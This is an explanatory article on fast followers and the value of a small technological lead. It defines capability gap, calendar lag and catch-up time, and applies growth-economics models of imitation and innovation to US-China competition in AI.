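# Fast followers and the strategic value of a small technological lead

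## Leaders, followers and how a lead is measured

A technological lead is the advantage a company or country has while it can do something its rivals cannot yet do. Many leads are short. A rival that comes second already knows the technology is possible, can often see roughly how it works, and tends to spend less to develop it. Business strategists, growth economists and military planners have considered the value of a short lead for decades. Governments and companies competing over advanced artificial intelligence, above all in the United States and China, now consider it too.

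What does one side gain by having a capability today if its rival will have nearly the same one in a few months for less money?

In June 2024 the American company Anthropic released Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then one of the strongest language models (programs that learn from large amounts of text to answer questions, write and code). Six months later the Chinese company DeepSeek released DeepSeek-V3, which scored slightly higher on general capability. According to Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, DeepSeek used about an eighth as much computation to train its model (3.4 × 10²⁴ arithmetic operations against 2.7 × 10²⁵). This comparison makes DeepSeek look slightly more efficient than it was, because it covers only the training run and leaves out salaries, failed experiments and whatever DeepSeek learned from others. It also leaves out the leaders' progress during those six months.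 By December 2024 OpenAI had released o1, which scored well above both models.

### The basic terms

The frontier is the highest level of capability anyone has reached at a given date, and the leader is whoever has reached it. OpenAI was the leader in March 2023, when it released GPT-4. A fast follower aims to match the leader soon after, mostly by building on what the leader has shown to work. DeepSeek did this with DeepSeek-V2, which by Epoch AI's count matched GPT-4 after about 14 months. A marginal lead is one of months or a few points of performance, rather than a whole generation of technology.

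Following can be a deliberate strategy, not just the result of failing to be first. Some observers describe China's AI strategy as "fast follow", a label that Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* adopts for a plan that starts with catching up in chip production. Business researchers use finer categories. *First-mover/pioneer strategies* (2012) lists entrants from first mover and pioneer through early or fast follower to late follower and laggard. It also cautions that researchers often call several firms first movers because they entered at about the same time, although strictly a market has only one. The same caution applies to AI.

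Innovation is discovering something nobody knew, while imitation is improving one's own technology with knowledge that already exists elsewhere. OpenAI innovated when it released o1-preview in September 2024, its first model to work through long chains of reasoning before answering. DeepSeek's reasoning model R1, released four months later, falls between the two. DeepSeek had to work out a method that OpenAI had not published, but it knew from the start that such a method existed.

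That knowledge is worth a good deal. Montgomery and Lieberman (1988), in *First Movers Advantages*, listed four things that help late entrants:

- They can free-ride on the pioneer's investments.
- They enter after much of the uncertainty about the technology and the market has gone.
- A break in the technology may open a new way in.
- The incumbent may be slow to adapt when conditions change.

Growth economists make a similar point about whole countries. In *Technology and Economic Development*, Acemoglu, Akcigit and Johnson (2026) describe a "technological advantage to being backward", because an economy behind the frontier can use what others have invented, while one at the frontier has to invent. The advantage depends on absorptive capacity, meaning the skills, equipment and organisation that a follower needs to make use of outside knowledge. Diffusion is the spread of knowledge, by any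 channel, from the frontier to those behind it. Adoption is the spread of a technology's use through an economy or a military. A country can be strong in one and weak in the other.

Three more terms are specific to AI. Compute is the computing power used to train, test and run AI models. An open-weight model is one whose developer publishes its trained parameters, so that anyone with the hardware can run it. A benchmark is a fixed set of test tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare models.

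### Lag, gap and catch-up time

"Six months ahead" can mean at least three things. The capability gap is the difference in performance between leader and follower on one date. The calendar lag is the time since the leader was where the follower is now. Catch-up time is how long the follower would need to match the leader if the leader stopped advancing. The three need to be kept separate, as they are in *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026), an economist's model of how two AI powers might agree to pause.

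Suppose capability is measured in points. The leader is at 100, the follower is at 88, and each gains 2 points a month. The gap is 12 points and the lag is six months, because the leader was at 88 six months ago. Neither number shows how long the follower would take to catch up, which depends on where its 2 points a month come from.

Suppose the follower initially gains 0.4 points a month from its own research and 1.6 from the leader, through published methods, hired staff or model outputs to learn from. The borrowed part shrinks in proportion as the gap narrows, since there is less left to borrow. If the leader stops at 100, the follower reaches about 96 after six months. The last four points take another six months, because most of that progress comes from the follower's own slow research.

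| Measure | Question | Answer in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gap | How much better is the leader today? | 12 points |
| Calendar lag | How long ago was the leader where the follower is now? | 6 months |
| Catch-up time | How long would the follower need if the leader stopped? | About 12 months |

The arithmetic behind the last row is Gan's. Let G be the gap, a the follower's own monthly progress, and δ the share of the gap that borrowing closes each month. The catch-up time is then

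T = (1/δ) × ln(1 + δG/a)

where ln is the natural logarithm. In the example G is 12, a is 0.4 and δ is 1.6/12, or about 13 percent, which gives 7.5 × ln 5, or roughly 12 months. How far T exceeds the lag depends only on the ratio of borrowed to own progress, here four to one. A follower that earned all 2 points by its own research would draw level in six months, exactly its lag.

Catch-up time can also be shorter than the lag. In Gan's main scenario, a follower six months behind needs 12 months to catch a leader that has halted. He took both figures from other forecasters' judgments. In another scenario, the follower has the same six-month lag but as much compute as the leader, and it borrows nothing from the leader. It catches up in 4.4 months because compute keeps growing in his model, so the follower can do the same research faster than the leader did six months earlier. Two followers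 with the same lag can therefore need very different amounts of time to catch up, and their model release dates would not show the difference.

*How to pace the US frontier*, the AI Futures Project's August 2026 proposals for slowing AI development, makes the same distinction. Its forecasters separate the "raw capabilities lead" of the United States from the time China would need to catch up if American companies halted. They estimate that the second is longer, because much of China's progress comes from algorithms discovered in America and from distillation (training one model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model).

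*Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, by the commentator scaling01 (2026), distinguishes a backward-looking gap, which is the calendar lag, from a forward-looking one, which is how long the follower will take to reach today's best model. The forward-looking gap is easy to confuse with catch-up time. It is a forecast that normally assumes the leader keeps advancing. In the example above it is six months, because a leader that keeps advancing also keeps supplying its follower with things to borrow.

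### Why measured leads are rough

Measuring a lead in AI requires a common scale. The best known is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), in which Epoch AI combines a model's results on many benchmarks into a single score. Epoch AI estimates how hard each benchmark is and how sharply it separates strong models from weak ones, then finds the capability score that best fits the model's results. To compare two groups of models, Epoch AI plots each group's best score over time. The vertical distance between the two curves is the capability gap, and the horizontal distance is the lag.

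Because scores are noisy, Epoch AI counts a model as having caught up when the remaining difference is not statistically significant. DeepSeek-V2 matched GPT-4 under this rule, scoring 125 against 126. A stricter rule would have given a longer lag.

Frontier scores also rise in steps as new models are released, which makes a lag hard to date. DeepSeek-V3 scored 132.3 when it was released in December 2024, and no earlier frontier model had exactly that score. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had scored 130.0 in June and o1-preview 134.6 in September, so DeepSeek was six months behind if counted from the first and three and a half if counted from the second. scaling01 prefers to fit a smooth trend to each side's releases and compare the trends. This treats both sides alike, but it hides any real break in the trend, such as a follower suddenly speeding up.

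The choice of benchmark matters more than either of these. When the Chinese company Moonshot AI announced its model Kimi K3 in July 2026, it published results on 35 benchmarks. By scaling01's count, 24 of them tested vision or agentic work (tasks in which a model acts over many steps), and none tested long documents or cyber skills. A follower can catch up in coding and remain well behind in mathematics. Public tests are also a problem because developers can train towards them. *How far behind are open models?*, a comparison across 17 benchmarks, found that open-weight models were further behind on the private tests than on the public ones.

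Lags based on public release dates are too short whenever the leader holds its models back for longer than the follower does. Anthropic released Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, for example, but scaling01 points out that Anthropic's employees had already had access to a version of it for about six weeks. Scores for the best models also don't measure how many copies each side has the compute to run.

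### What a lead is worth

A lead can pay in two ways: for as long as it lasts, or through something it makes possible that outlasts it. A simple piece of accounting keeps them apart:

value of a lead = (monthly advantage while ahead × months ahead) + (chance of turning the lead into a lasting gain × size of that gain)

The monthly advantage is whatever the leader can get each month that its rival cannot, such as higher prices, new customers or a military option. It grows with the capability gap but also depends on adoption, because a capability that nobody uses gives no advantage. The months ahead are the time until the rival can do the same. The calendar lag is a fair first estimate of that time as long as both sides keep their present pace.

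A lasting gain is one the leader keeps after the rival catches up, such as customers who do not switch back, a technical standard, a research programme that runs faster than the rival's, or victory in a war. The chance is the probability that the leader secures such a gain before the rival catches up, and the size is what the gain would be worth.

Suppose a company spends $10 million to reach a capability, and a rival matches it six months later for $3 million. Being ahead brings in $1 million a month. The leader has earned $6 million from a head start that cost it $7 million more than following would have, so on the monthly advantage alone it should have waited. But if the head start also brings a more than 1 percent chance of a lasting gain worth $100 million, leading becomes the better choice. Nobody can tell from the evidence whether such a chance is 1 percent or 3 percent, which is a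 good part of why informed people still disagree about small leads.

The accounting has no estimated parameters, and it leaves out some considerations, including harm. Both Gan and the AI Futures Project treat fast AI development as risking catastrophe, which would enter the sum as a lasting loss with its own probability. The accounting also omits a leader's option to use up some of its lead. The AI Futures Project wants the United States to slow down and use the time to make AI safer, speeding up again if China comes too close. A leader planning to do this would most need to know the catch-up time.

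Most of the dispute about small leads is over the sizes of these quantities, and there are three main views. On one view, followers copy so quickly and cheaply that the leader stays only a few months ahead and is unlikely to make a lasting gain, so a small lead is worth little more than what it earns while it lasts.

Others argue that a small lead can be decisive because it can bring a very large and lasting gain, such as the right to set the rules for AI or even a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a lead large enough to dominate all rivals. Anthropic holds that democracies must lead in AI and that their main task is not to squander their existing advantage. The company sells frontier models, so it has a commercial interest in that conclusion.

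On the remaining view, the monthly advantage comes mostly from cheap and widespread use, so a country with a slightly weaker model in every factory may do better than one with the best model in a few laboratories. Klaassen and McDonald, in *America is Running the Wrong AI Race*, object to treating US-Chinese competition as a winner-takes-all contest to train the most powerful model. Kyle Chan, in written testimony to the House select committee on the Chinese Communist Party, granted that the United States would hold the decisive advantage if only compute and the race to artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people across all mental work) mattered.

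## What growth economics says about copying and inventing

Economists have studied followers mostly as poorer countries trying to catch up with richer ones. The usual starting point is a 1951 essay by Alexander Gerschenkron, an economic historian at Harvard, which later became the opening chapter of *Economic Backwardness in Historical Perspective* (Gerschenkron, 1962). He argued that a country that industrialises late tends to develop at a different speed and in a different way because it started late. Many of his contemporaries thought that each country would follow the same path as the countries ahead of it. Gerschenkron thought this was only half true, though he accepted that Germany had broadly followed England's path.

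Latecomers grow quickly partly because they borrow technology. *Alexander Gerschenkron* (Fishlow 2003) summarizes the theory that the more backward a country is, the more it relies on advanced foreign technology instead of its own techniques, and the larger its factories tend to be. Its industry then grows in a spurt, faster than the pioneers' did. But borrowing takes capital, skilled workers and entrepreneurs, which backward countries are short of. Gerschenkron argued that latecomers find substitutes. In Germany, large banks supplied the capital, while in Russia, which was further behind, the state supplied it, partly by holding down consumption to force up saving.

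Fishlow admires Gerschenkron's theory but lists some weaknesses. It draws mainly on countries that succeeded, while the many failures now look more important. It also pays little attention to who controls the state that intervenes. Gerschenkron explained why a follower might grow fast but not how close to the leader it would end up, which matters for judging what a lead is worth.

### How far behind a follower settles

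Nelson and Phelps (1966) expressed the idea as an equation in *Investment in Humans, Technological Diffusion, and Economic Growth*. They were interested in education, and noticed that better-educated American farmers took up new seeds and methods earlier. They reasoned that education helps people judge which new techniques are worth trying. A farmer who can't follow the technical journals does better to wait until his neighbours have succeeded.

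They distinguished two levels of technology. T is the level that would be in use if knowledge spread instantly, and A is the level actually in use. T grows at a constant rate, written here as g. In the simplest version of their model, A is just T as it stood some years ago, with a shorter delay for a better-educated population. They found this unsatisfactory, because the delay stays the same however profitable the unused techniques become. So they proposed instead that A rises in proportion to the gap:

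dA/dt = φ(T − A)

The left side is how fast the follower improves, and φ is the share of the gap it closes per unit of time. Education raises φ.

Suppose the follower is growing faster than the frontier. Then the gap narrows relative to A, there is less to borrow, and the follower slows down. If it is growing more slowly than the frontier, the gap widens and the follower speeds up. It comes to rest when both grow at the same rate, g, which happens when

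A/T = φ/(φ + g)

So the follower ends up growing exactly as fast as the leader without ever drawing level. Nelson and Phelps stopped at the size of the gap, but the calendar lag takes only one more step. If the frontier was at the follower's present level L years ago, then A = T × e^(−gL), and therefore

L = ln(1 + g/φ)/g

Suppose that in AI φ is 2 a year, so the follower closes about a sixth of the remaining gap each month. If the frontier growth rate is 1 a year, T multiplies by about 2.7 annually, and if it is 4, T multiplies by about 55. These figures are illustrative, not estimates.

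| Frontier growth, g (per year) | Follower's level, as a share of the frontier | Calendar lag | Time to reach 95% of the frontier if it stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 80% | 5.4 months | 8 months |
| 1 | 67% | 4.9 months | 11 months |
| 4 | 33% | 3.3 months | 16 months |

Faster frontier growth shortens the follower's lag in time but widens its gap in level. A faster leader leaves more to borrow, so the follower also grows faster and reaches the frontier's past levels sooner. But the frontier grows so much in those 3.3 months that the follower is at only a third of its level. Under the fixed delay that Nelson and Phelps rejected, the lag would stay at 4.9 months, and frontier growth of 4 a year would leave the follower at 20 percent of the frontier.

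The last column stops at 95 percent because this follower never fully closes the gap. It does no research of its own, and the amount it can borrow shrinks toward zero as it approaches the leader. Gan's formula, given earlier, yields a finite catch-up time because it includes the follower's own progress. Between the second and third rows, the calendar lag falls by a third, so someone who watched only release dates would conclude that the leader was losing its lead, but the time needed to catch a halted leader rises by about 40 percent.

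Part of this result depends on the assumption that the frontier grows by a constant percentage. If the frontier instead gains a steady 2 points a month, as in the example used earlier to define the lag, and φ is still 2 a year, the follower settles 12 points and six months behind. If the frontier then doubles its pace to 4 points a month, the gap doubles to 24 points and the lag stays at six months. A faster frontier widens the gap on either scale, but it shortens the lag only on the scale where growth is a constant percentage.

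### Copying gets dearer

The follower in this equation makes no decisions. In later models, firms choose between copying and inventing based on the cost of each. Barro and Sala-i-Martin (1995), in *Technological Diffusion, Convergence, and Growth*, assume that copying is cheaper than inventing only over some range, and that it becomes more expensive as the follower catches up. A follower copies the easiest ideas first, so the remaining ideas are fewer and harder to use.

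A follower on a fixed budget slows down as it catches up if each new idea costs more to copy. Suppose a follower that has copied half of the leader's ideas can copy the next one for half the cost of inventing it, while a follower that has copied 90 percent must pay 90 percent of that cost. With a budget that would pay for ten inventions a year, the follower can copy 20 ideas a year when it is halfway there, but only about 11 when it has copied 90 percent.

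Barro and Sala-i-Martin use this to explain conditional convergence, the tendency of a country to grow faster the further it is below its own long-run level, which may be well below that of the richest countries. They also argue that where intellectual property rights are weak, leaders have too little incentive to invent, because others take part of the benefit, and followers have too much incentive to copy. The measured costs of imitation among firms are part of the case that followers erode small leads.

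### When to stop copying

If copying yields less and less as the frontier gets closer, a follower should at some point put its effort into inventing. Acemoglu, Aghion and Zilibotti (2006), in *Distance to Frontier, Selection, and Economic Growth*, ask when, and what happens to a country that misses the moment. In its simplest form their model has one term for each activity:

next year's level = η × (the frontier's level) + γ × (the country's own level)

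The first term is imitation, which draws on what the world already knows, and the second is innovation, which builds on what the country itself knows. Dividing through by the country's level gives its growth rate, η/a + γ − 1, where a is that level as a share of the frontier. Imitation adds a lot to growth when a is small and less as a rises.

A country can organise itself to copy or to invent. Copying benefits from heavy investment by large, established firms, which can keep their existing managers. Inventing depends more on picking the right people and firms, so it goes with younger companies, shorter relationships and a readiness to replace managers. In this example, η is 0.06 and γ is 0.94 for a country organised to copy, while η is 0.02 and γ is 1.00 for one organised to invent, and the frontier grows at 2 percent a year. These numbers are again made up for illustration.

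| Country's level, as a share of the frontier | Growth if organised to copy | Growth if organised to invent |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 6% | 4% |
| 67% | 3% | 3% |
| 75% | 2% | 2.7% |
| 100% | 0% | 2% |

The best time for a country to switch from copying to inventing is when it reaches two-thirds of the frontier. A country that switches at half gives up two percentage points of growth a year. Acemoglu, Aghion and Zilibotti think poorer countries may switch too soon, and they see a case for investment subsidies, or even limits on competition, to keep such countries copying for longer. A country that never switches stops catching up at 75 percent of the frontier, where its growth has fallen to the frontier's own rate of 2 percent. By switching, it could have reached the frontier.

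Economists call this the middle-income trap, in which the growth that carried a country out of poverty fades well before the country is rich. Subsidies that helped early on make the trap more likely, because they create firms that profit from the old arrangement. In the 2002 working-paper version, these firms bribe politicians to keep it. In the Nelson–Phelps model, a follower's distance from the frontier reflects how well it can absorb knowledge, whereas here the obstacle is political and comes from the people who made catching up succeed.

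Some countries and firms stay behind the technological frontier because it is more profitable. *Catch-up and Fall-back through Innovation and Imitation* (Benhabib, Perla and Tonetti, 2014) models countries or firms that divide their investment between inventing and copying, with copying more productive the further behind they are. They split into innovators and imitators. Imitators that start far back catch up to a certain fraction of the frontier level and stop there. Those that start above that fraction let themselves fall back to it, because free-riding costs less than keeping up. A rich country in the model may therefore choose to lose ground.

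Benhabib, Brunet and Hager (2020) point out in *Innovation and Imitation* that growth eventually stops if firms only imitate and there is a best firm to imitate, because everyone ends up level with that firm and has nothing left to copy. In their model, firms stand on a ladder. Each period, some climb a rung by innovating, while those on the bottom rung either copy a firm higher up or leapfrog the best firm to a new rung. The frontier keeps moving and the gap between first and last stays stable, but no firm keeps its place for good. A top firm that fails to innovate in a period loses ground to those that do.

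### Why the distance stays stable

Acemoglu has since returned to the subject with two other co-authors, in a handbook chapter of January 2026. Acemoglu and colleagues leave the choice between copying and inventing aside at first and ask how firms decide how much to spend on new technology of any kind. Each unit of effort yields θ × q^(−ε) of progress, where q is the country's technology as a share of the frontier's, θ is its absorptive capacity, and ε measures how strongly backwardness helps. Firms spend until a further unit of effort just pays for itself. The country then settles at

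q = (θβπ / (Γ(ρ + g)))^(1/ε)

In the numerator, π is the profit on a new product and β is the share the firm can expect to keep rather than lose to corruption or expropriation. In the denominator, Γ is the cost of the effort, ρ is how heavily people discount the future, and g is the frontier's growth rate.

The country grows at the frontier's rate for the reason Nelson and Phelps found, so bad schools or courts leave it poorer than others without permanently slowing its growth.

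Reforms speed up growth only until the country settles at a higher level relative to the leader. Several years of growth well above the leader's are therefore consistent with a follower that will overtake the leader or one that will settle at 80 percent of the leader's level.

With the values that Acemoglu and colleagues use to draw their diagram, the follower is at about 55 percent of the frontier and 40 years behind it. If absorptive capacity is 50 percent higher, the follower reaches 80 percent and the lag falls to 15 years. If frontier growth doubles instead, from 1.5 to 3 percent a year, the follower drops to 36 percent but its lag shortens to 34 years. This matches the Nelson–Phelps pattern only in part, because the lag is just 26 years when the frontier grows at 0.5 percent, so raising growth from 0.5 to 1.5 percent lengthens it. Faster frontier growth widens the gap across the whole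 range, which makes a wider gap a more dependable prediction than a shorter lag.

### Absorptive capacity

How much a follower gains from being behind depends on θ. Research spending, universities, technical training and good management all raise it. Nelson and Phelps considered only education, and they admitted that their evidence from farming did not isolate its effect, since some farmers were both educated and progressive because they came from prosperous, progressive families.

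Acemoglu and colleagues also consider a threshold below which a country's absorptive capacity, its ability to use outside knowledge, drops sharply. Countries above the threshold still settle at a stable distance from the frontier. Those below it lose the advantage of backwardness and may settle much further behind or keep falling behind indefinitely.

Frontier technology may not suit a follower, even a capable one. Seeds are the clearest case, because companies breed them to resist the pests of the places where they work. Moscona and Sastry, whose results the 2026 chapter reproduces, compared 63 countries and found that new varieties are much less likely to reach a country whose pests differ from those in the country of origin. They attribute up to a fifth of international differences in farm productivity to technology made for somewhere else. Acemoglu and colleagues similarly give a brief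 warning that AI models built to save on what is scarce in rich economies may suit poorer ones badly and widen the gap between them.

It is less clear whether a follower's own research helps it copy. Research and imitation may compete for the same engineers, or people may need to do research themselves to understand what others have found. A study of Chinese firms allows for both possibilities and is the closest thing to a direct test of the trade-off between research and imitation.

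### What the evidence supports

The broadest support comes from the distribution of income across countries. Growth rates vary widely from decade to decade, yet Acemoglu and colleagues describe the world distribution of income as largely stable since the 1950s, with only a small increase in its spread. That stability fits well with a model in which every country ends up growing at the frontier's rate, but not with a simple belief that latecomers catch up. Fishlow noted in 2003 that the general convergence that had seemed under way in the 1960s had not happened, even though several East Asian economies had surged ahead.

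Evidence on what sets each country's distance is weaker. Richer countries had more telegrams per person in 1900, more telephone lines in 1950 and more internet users in 2000. Countries with more graduates, better management and stronger legal systems are also more productive. These correlations fit the model, but Acemoglu and colleagues caution that they do not establish causes. A rich country can afford more universities, so graduates and productivity would be correlated even if universities did nothing to help countries absorb foreign technology. Acemoglu and colleagues cite separate causal evidence for many of the factors, but they do not try to measure θ in their chapter.

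König, Song and colleagues followed 123,368 Chinese manufacturing firms from 2007 to 2012 in *From Imitation to Innovation* (2020 working paper, published in *Econometrica* in 2022). In their model, an imitating firm meets another firm at random and, if the other is more productive, has some chance of moving up a step. An innovating firm may make its own discovery, and if it fails, it may still learn from a firm it meets. Imitation works well for firms near the bottom because they nearly always meet a more productive firm. Firms near the top have few others to learn from, so they must innovate.

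König and colleagues counted a firm as an innovator if it reported any spending on research and development in 2007, as 15 percent did. The share rose with productivity, as the theory requires, but only from 11.6 percent in the least productive tenth of firms to 20 percent in the top hundredth. It rose much more with size, reaching nearly half among the very largest firms. In a market without distortions, size and productivity would go together, so König and colleagues take the weaker link with productivity as a sign that easy credit and official favour, more than ability, decide who does research in China.

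Among firms that did no research, the less productive ones improved faster. This looks like catch-up by imitation, but some of it could be measurement error. If the 2007 estimate of a firm's productivity was too low, the firm will appear to have improved by 2012 even if nothing changed. König and colleagues include this kind of error in their model. The fitted model also gives overall productivity growth of 3.6 percent a year, close to the actual figure for the period, which they did not use in the fitting.

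They then used the model to test different policies. A subsidy that moderately increases research speeds up growth, but a very large one slows it because firms that would have learned more by copying stop copying. They also fitted the model to Taiwanese plants and found that research there was more productive and knowledge spread faster. China would have grown considerably faster with Taiwan's research productivity, even with its existing distortions. *Innovation versus imitation* (2022), their short account for a general audience, concludes that further increases in research spending are neither necessary nor sufficient to sustain Chinese growth.

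This is good evidence that copying and inventing compete for resources and that the right mix depends on distance from the frontier. It is more limited as evidence about China as a fast follower. The firms were learning mostly from one another, and foreign technology enters only in an extension of the model. The data end in 2012, when research spending was a smaller share of the economy than the 2.4 percent it reached by 2020. Some Chinese firms also relabel ordinary expenses as research to collect tax breaks, which makes it harder to tell innovators from imitators, though König and colleagues allow for this in another version of the model. The study also excludes, by design, every firm that closed during those five years.

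### From countries to AI laboratories

None of these models was built for a contest in which the lag is a matter of months. The Nelson–Phelps equation does carry over in one respect, because the follower's long-run share of the frontier depends only on the ratio of g to φ, whatever the unit of time. A country that closes 4 percent of its gap each year behind a frontier growing at 2 percent settles at 67 percent of the frontier, as does the AI follower with φ = 2 and g = 1. The country's lag is 20 years, and the AI follower's is 4.9 months.

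As with the two followers in Gan's scenarios, a steady six-month lag would not show how much Chinese laboratories were borrowing, or how well they would do if the American leaders cut off access to their work.

The comparison with countries begins to fail when the leader can restrict what followers learn. Nelson and Phelps define T as a stock of knowledge available to anyone able to use it, and φ depends only on the follower. An AI company can lower φ by keeping its methods secret, restricting access to its models or holding back its best one. The equation gives a rough estimate of the effect. If φ falls from 2 to 1 while the frontier grows at 1 a year, the follower slips from 67 to 50 percent of the frontier and its lag grows from 4.9 to 8.3 months. The change would also take effect quickly. With φ at 2, the follower covers half the distance to a new steady state in under three months, whereas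 the country in the previous example would need almost 12 years.

Whether laboratories and governments can actually cut the flow by half is a separate matter, and it depends on which channels the followers use.

The model in Acemoglu and colleagues also leaves out compute. It deliberately has no capital, and technology in it is a range of products that workers can make once they know how. That simplification is useful for many purposes, but an AI laboratory may know how to train a better model and lack the chips to do it. Compute can be counted as part of absorptive capacity, since a follower needs it to turn a published method into a working model. But unlike a method engineers have already learned, chips have to be bought, and a rival's government can block their sale.

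The models also take the frontier's growth as given, which is reasonable for a small country whose progress hardly affects the world's, but doubtful for two rivals that together account for most of the frontier. A leader might speed up because a follower is close behind. It might also use its best systems to do research. Its growth would then depend on how far ahead it already was, and the pull that brings everyone to the same growth rate might become too weak to do so. Evidence on this second possibility comes from AI research, not from the history of nations.

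Another difficulty is that only a few laboratories are near the AI frontier, so chance doesn't average out as it does across 123,368 firms. Benhabib, Brunet and Hager also study versions of their model with a limited number of firms, in which the distance from first to last fluctuates by chance and occasionally becomes large. One laboratory's good idea could double a lead without any lasting change in the underlying conditions, and another's could wipe the lead out. They also note that firms far below the frontier rarely survive. A country that falls behind is poorer but still exists, whereas a laboratory may close or stop training its own models, so the lags that remain visible are those of followers who kept up.

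The question of when to switch from copying to inventing seems to apply directly to AI. A laboratory short of compute has to decide whether its next training run should reproduce something the leader has shown to work or try an idea of its own. The growth models suggest copying while far behind and inventing when close, and the Chinese study suggests that inventing too early does harm. But nobody has a measure of "close" for AI that matches the one economists use for productivity. A short lag in time doesn't settle the matter, because in the table for φ = 2, a follower about four months behind may be at anything from a third to two-thirds of the frontier's level, depending on how fast the frontier moves.

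In 1951, before his famous essay on backwardness, Gerschenkron examined the growth of Soviet machinery output, which looked extraordinary by the official method. As Fishlow recounts, he showed that the figures were not false, but that weighting the machines by their 1926–27 values was enough to greatly exaggerate the growth. A capability score that combines many benchmarks can be distorted in the same way by the weights it gives them.

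The growth models leave out rivalry entirely. In all of them, a country that settles at 67 percent of the frontier has done well, since its income grows as fast as the leader's, it pays less for research, and nobody is worse off when somebody else is ahead. In a price war or an arms race, being behind can itself do harm, so two-thirds of the frontier may be plenty or may be useless. The models can help estimate a lead's length in months, which is one part of its value, but they include no reward for being first.

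Barro and Sala-i-Martin come closest to addressing the value of leading, by examining the leader's incentives. If most of a leader's discoveries reach its followers within months, the leader gets only part of the return on its research, so it does less research than would be best for leader and followers together. A follower that depends on the leader for most of its progress then slows down too. Successful copying can therefore reduce the supply of discoveries to copy, and the follower has no reason to take that into account when deciding how much to copy.

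## The case that followers erode a small lead

Barro and Sala-i-Martin's worry about leaders' incentives matters only if discoveries reach followers quickly and cheaply. Economists who study companies have tried to measure the speed and cost of this spread, mostly with American data from the 1970s and 1980s. Their results are the main evidence for the view that a small lead is worth little because followers soon copy the leader.

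The argument has four steps:

- The leader's success shows everyone else that the thing is possible, and roughly how to do it.
- Details leak out through products, publications and people who change jobs.
- Followers avoid most of the leader's dead ends, so they need less money and less time.
- The lead runs out before the leader has earned much from it.

Each step can be true while the next one is false. A rival may know exactly how to make a drug and still need years to test its own version. Or it may catch up within a year, but only after the leader has made its money.

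### The durable lead assumption

In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, Abiri (2025), a law professor at Peking University, makes this argument about AI. He criticises governments that put off regulating AI because they want to win the race first. He argues that they rely on a "durable lead assumption", the belief that a country can speed up for a while by dropping its safety rules and so gain a lead that rivals can't quickly close or leapfrog. Supporters of this assumption usually argue that rivals will struggle to pay for data centres that cost billions, that export controls keep the best chips away from them, and that customers who have built a model into their software won't want to switch.

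Abiri replies that AI leads disappear within months. He cites figures from Stanford's annual AI Index on the gap between the best American and Chinese models. On Chatbot Arena, where users vote for the better of two anonymous answers, the gap shrank from 9.3 percent in January 2024 to 1.7 percent in February 2025. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, it shrank from 17.5 percentage points at the end of 2023 to 0.3 at the end of 2024. Over the same period, the United States had about ten times as much AI computing capacity as China and far more private investment.

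The gap has narrowed, but by less than these numbers suggest. Arena ratings, like chess ratings, have no natural zero, so a percentage difference between two of them means little. Once the leader nears MMLU's maximum score, its score can't rise much further, so a follower that stays six months behind will still appear to catch up.

One of Abiri's explanations is that AI gets cheaper quickly. The cost of training a model as good as GPT-3 fell from $4.6 million in 2020 to $450,000 in 2022, or about 70 percent a year. At that rate, a follower that trains an equivalent model six months after the leader pays about 55 percent as much, even if it has learned nothing from the leader. A follower's lower training cost is therefore weak evidence that it copied the leader. Falling costs alone don't shorten the lead, because the leader also pays less and can spend the savings on a stronger model.

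His other explanations are closer to the usual idea of a leak. Developers openly released about two-thirds of the foundation models (large general-purpose models) of 2023, up from 44 percent in 2022, although those shares cover models of every strength, not just the frontier. Nearly half of the top AI researchers in 2022 had done their undergraduate degrees in China, and researchers change jobs often. A confidentiality agreement can stop them from passing on particular secrets but not from using their general skill and experience.

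Abiri concedes that racing might be rational if a year of superiority were enough to secure critical infrastructure, set the dominant standards or achieve a breakthrough in defence. He doubts that a year would be enough, and he also argues that racing makes countries less safe, which is a separate issue from whether leads erode. Evidence that leads are short doesn't show what a leader could do with a year.

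### How soon rivals find out

In a 1985 paper, the economist Edwin Mansfield estimated from data on 100 American firms that competitors generally knew about a firm's decision to develop a new product or process within 12 to 18 months. The details of how the product or process worked generally leaked out within about a year.

Some know-how leaks because engineers talk to each other. Von Hippel (1988) explains in *The Sources of Innovation* that much of the know-how an engineer needs is too specialised for anyone to have published it. Developing it again in-house is slow and expensive, and engineers at competing firms that make similar products are the most likely to have it already.

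Researchers who track citations find longer lags. *How Rapidly Does Science Leak Out?* gives a typical lag between firms of 3.3 years for science and 4.8 years for technology. A citation comes later than the leak because the second firm has to do its own work before it can cite anything. So the two sets of results are compatible if firms hear about a rival's work within a year or so and then need several more years to build on it.

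### What copying costs

Mansfield had already studied the cost of copying with Mark Schwartz and Samuel Wagner in a 1981 paper. In *Microeconomics of Technological Innovation*, he calls it the first empirical study of the topic. The three collected data on 48 new products from firms in the chemical, drug, electronics and machinery industries. Competitors had already copied 34 of the products, and for the other 14 the innovating firm estimated the cost and time of copying. The cost included everything from applied research to building a plant and starting up marketing. The time ran from the start of the copier's research to the day its product went on sale.

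On average, copying cost about 65 percent as much as the original development and took about 70 percent as long. But for half of the products, copying cost either less than 40 percent or more than 90 percent of what the innovator had spent. For about one product in seven, copying was no cheaper, often because the innovator's long experience with related products had given it know-how that its rivals lacked and that patents don't disclose.

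These ratios make leading look better than it did in the earlier example of how a lead pays. In that example, the rival matched a $10 million capability for $3 million, leaving the leader $1 million worse off than if it had followed. At Mansfield's average ratio, the rival would have paid $6.5 million, and the leader would have been $2.5 million better off than if it had followed.

The length of the lead also depends on when the follower starts work, which the 70 percent figure leaves out. For a product that takes the leader three years to develop, the table shows the months between the leader's launch and the follower's, depending on when the follower starts and how fast it copies.

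| When the follower starts | Copying takes 40% as long | Copying takes 70% as long | Copying takes as long |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 months into the leader's project, on hearing of it | None (follower launches first) | 4 | 15 |
| When the leader launches | 14 | 25 | 36 |
| A year after the launch, when the details are out | 26 | 37 | 48 |

Against a copier of average speed, the same product could give its inventor a lead of four months or three years. The first row favours the follower too much, because a follower can't avoid dead ends that the leader hasn't reached yet. Even so, a leader may gain as much by hiding its plans as by making its product hard to copy.

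The lead also depends on how long the original project took. If an AI laboratory develops a model in nine months, a rival that starts copying at launch and needs 70 percent as long will take about six months. A six-month lag therefore doesn't show that AI models are easier to copy than chemicals or machinery were in the 1970s, because AI models may just take less time to develop.

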